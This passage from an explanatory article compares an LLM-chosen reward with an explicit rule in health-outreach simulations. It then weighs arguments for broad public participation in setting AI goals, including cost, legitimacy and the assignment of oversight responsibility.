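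In the simulations, health workers could call 210 of 2,100 women in each of 12 rounds. The table shows results with and without an added instruction not to change how benefits were distributed among other groups. The explicit rule maximised the sum of the scores.

| Who chooses the reward | Added instruction? | Combined gain for priority groups | Unintended shift between other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
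| Language model | No | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Language model | Yes | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Explicit rule | No | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Explicit rule | Yes | 15.4% | 0.099 |

Asking the language model to protect other groups eliminated the gain and barely reduced the side effects. Adding the same aim to the explicit rule cut the unintended shift by about two thirds and preserved the gain. The language model was Gemini Pro, so a current model might balance the priorities better, but it would still need a decision about how to trade them off.

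With an explicit rule, small errors in the scores cause only a limited loss. If each score is within about 10% of its true value, Verma and colleagues' bound implies that the chosen program is at most 19% worse than the best candidate, as measured by the user's rule.

The simulations used anonymised data on the women's incomes, education, ages and listening habits, but the researchers generated the effects of phone calls artificially. They also wrote the requests, by systematically combining priorities. The experiments therefore show how to balance aims within one request, but they don't show how health workers and mothers would settle a disagreement. Verma and colleagues suggest extending the method to requests from several users.

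### Should more people set the goal?

One argument for wide participation is that local people know things a central designer doesn't. For example, a health worker may know that older women in one district have trouble travelling to a clinic. But a designer can use this knowledge without giving the health worker control over the goal, and the health worker may not know what women elsewhere would lose under a new priority. Simulated results for every affected group could help people use local knowledge without overlooking such losses.

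The argument from legitimacy is stronger for choosing the goal itself. People who have to live with a system have a claim to help decide what it is for, and Koster and colleagues point out that AI researchers may be biased or unrepresentative. A vote doesn't automatically solve this, since their participants came from crowdsourcing platforms in the UK and the USA, and the researchers chose the game and the majority rule. Tacchetti and colleagues add that voting alone leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. Participants could discuss the options first and vote on how to combine their preferences, but someone would still have to decide whom to invite.

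Participation is also expensive. The Democratic AI experiments paid people up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes, or as much as £38,000 for 4,776 participants, in addition to the cost of the pilot games. Virtual players let designers test many rules without paying for new votes each time, but they are less reliable under unfamiliar rules. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a circular problem in which finding a good rule requires accurate models of people, but those models require data on how people behave under that rule. A large vote would be excessive for a small kitchen simulation, but for a system that affects thousands of people, it could cost much less than optimising the wrong goal.

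Another objection is that people make mistakes, change their minds and may misstate their preferences to influence the result. But Ana, Ben and Chloe would still disagree if one engineer made the decision, and their disagreement would be missing from the data. Repeating questions can separate mistakes from stable differences, and publishing the rule for combining answers lets people challenge how the designers handled those differences.

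The hardest objection is that if a reward based on hundreds of votes leads to harm, the voters, the researchers who combined their votes and the organisation that used the result could all blame one another. Wang and colleagues call for appropriate oversight of systems like M3HF but leave the safeguards to future work. Koster and colleagues present Democratic AI as a way to develop policies, with elected representatives still responsible for implementing them. An organisation could divide responsibility for a team of agents in the same way, by letting participants choose among goals and naming a person who must approve the final reward, monitor its effects and stop the system if necessary.
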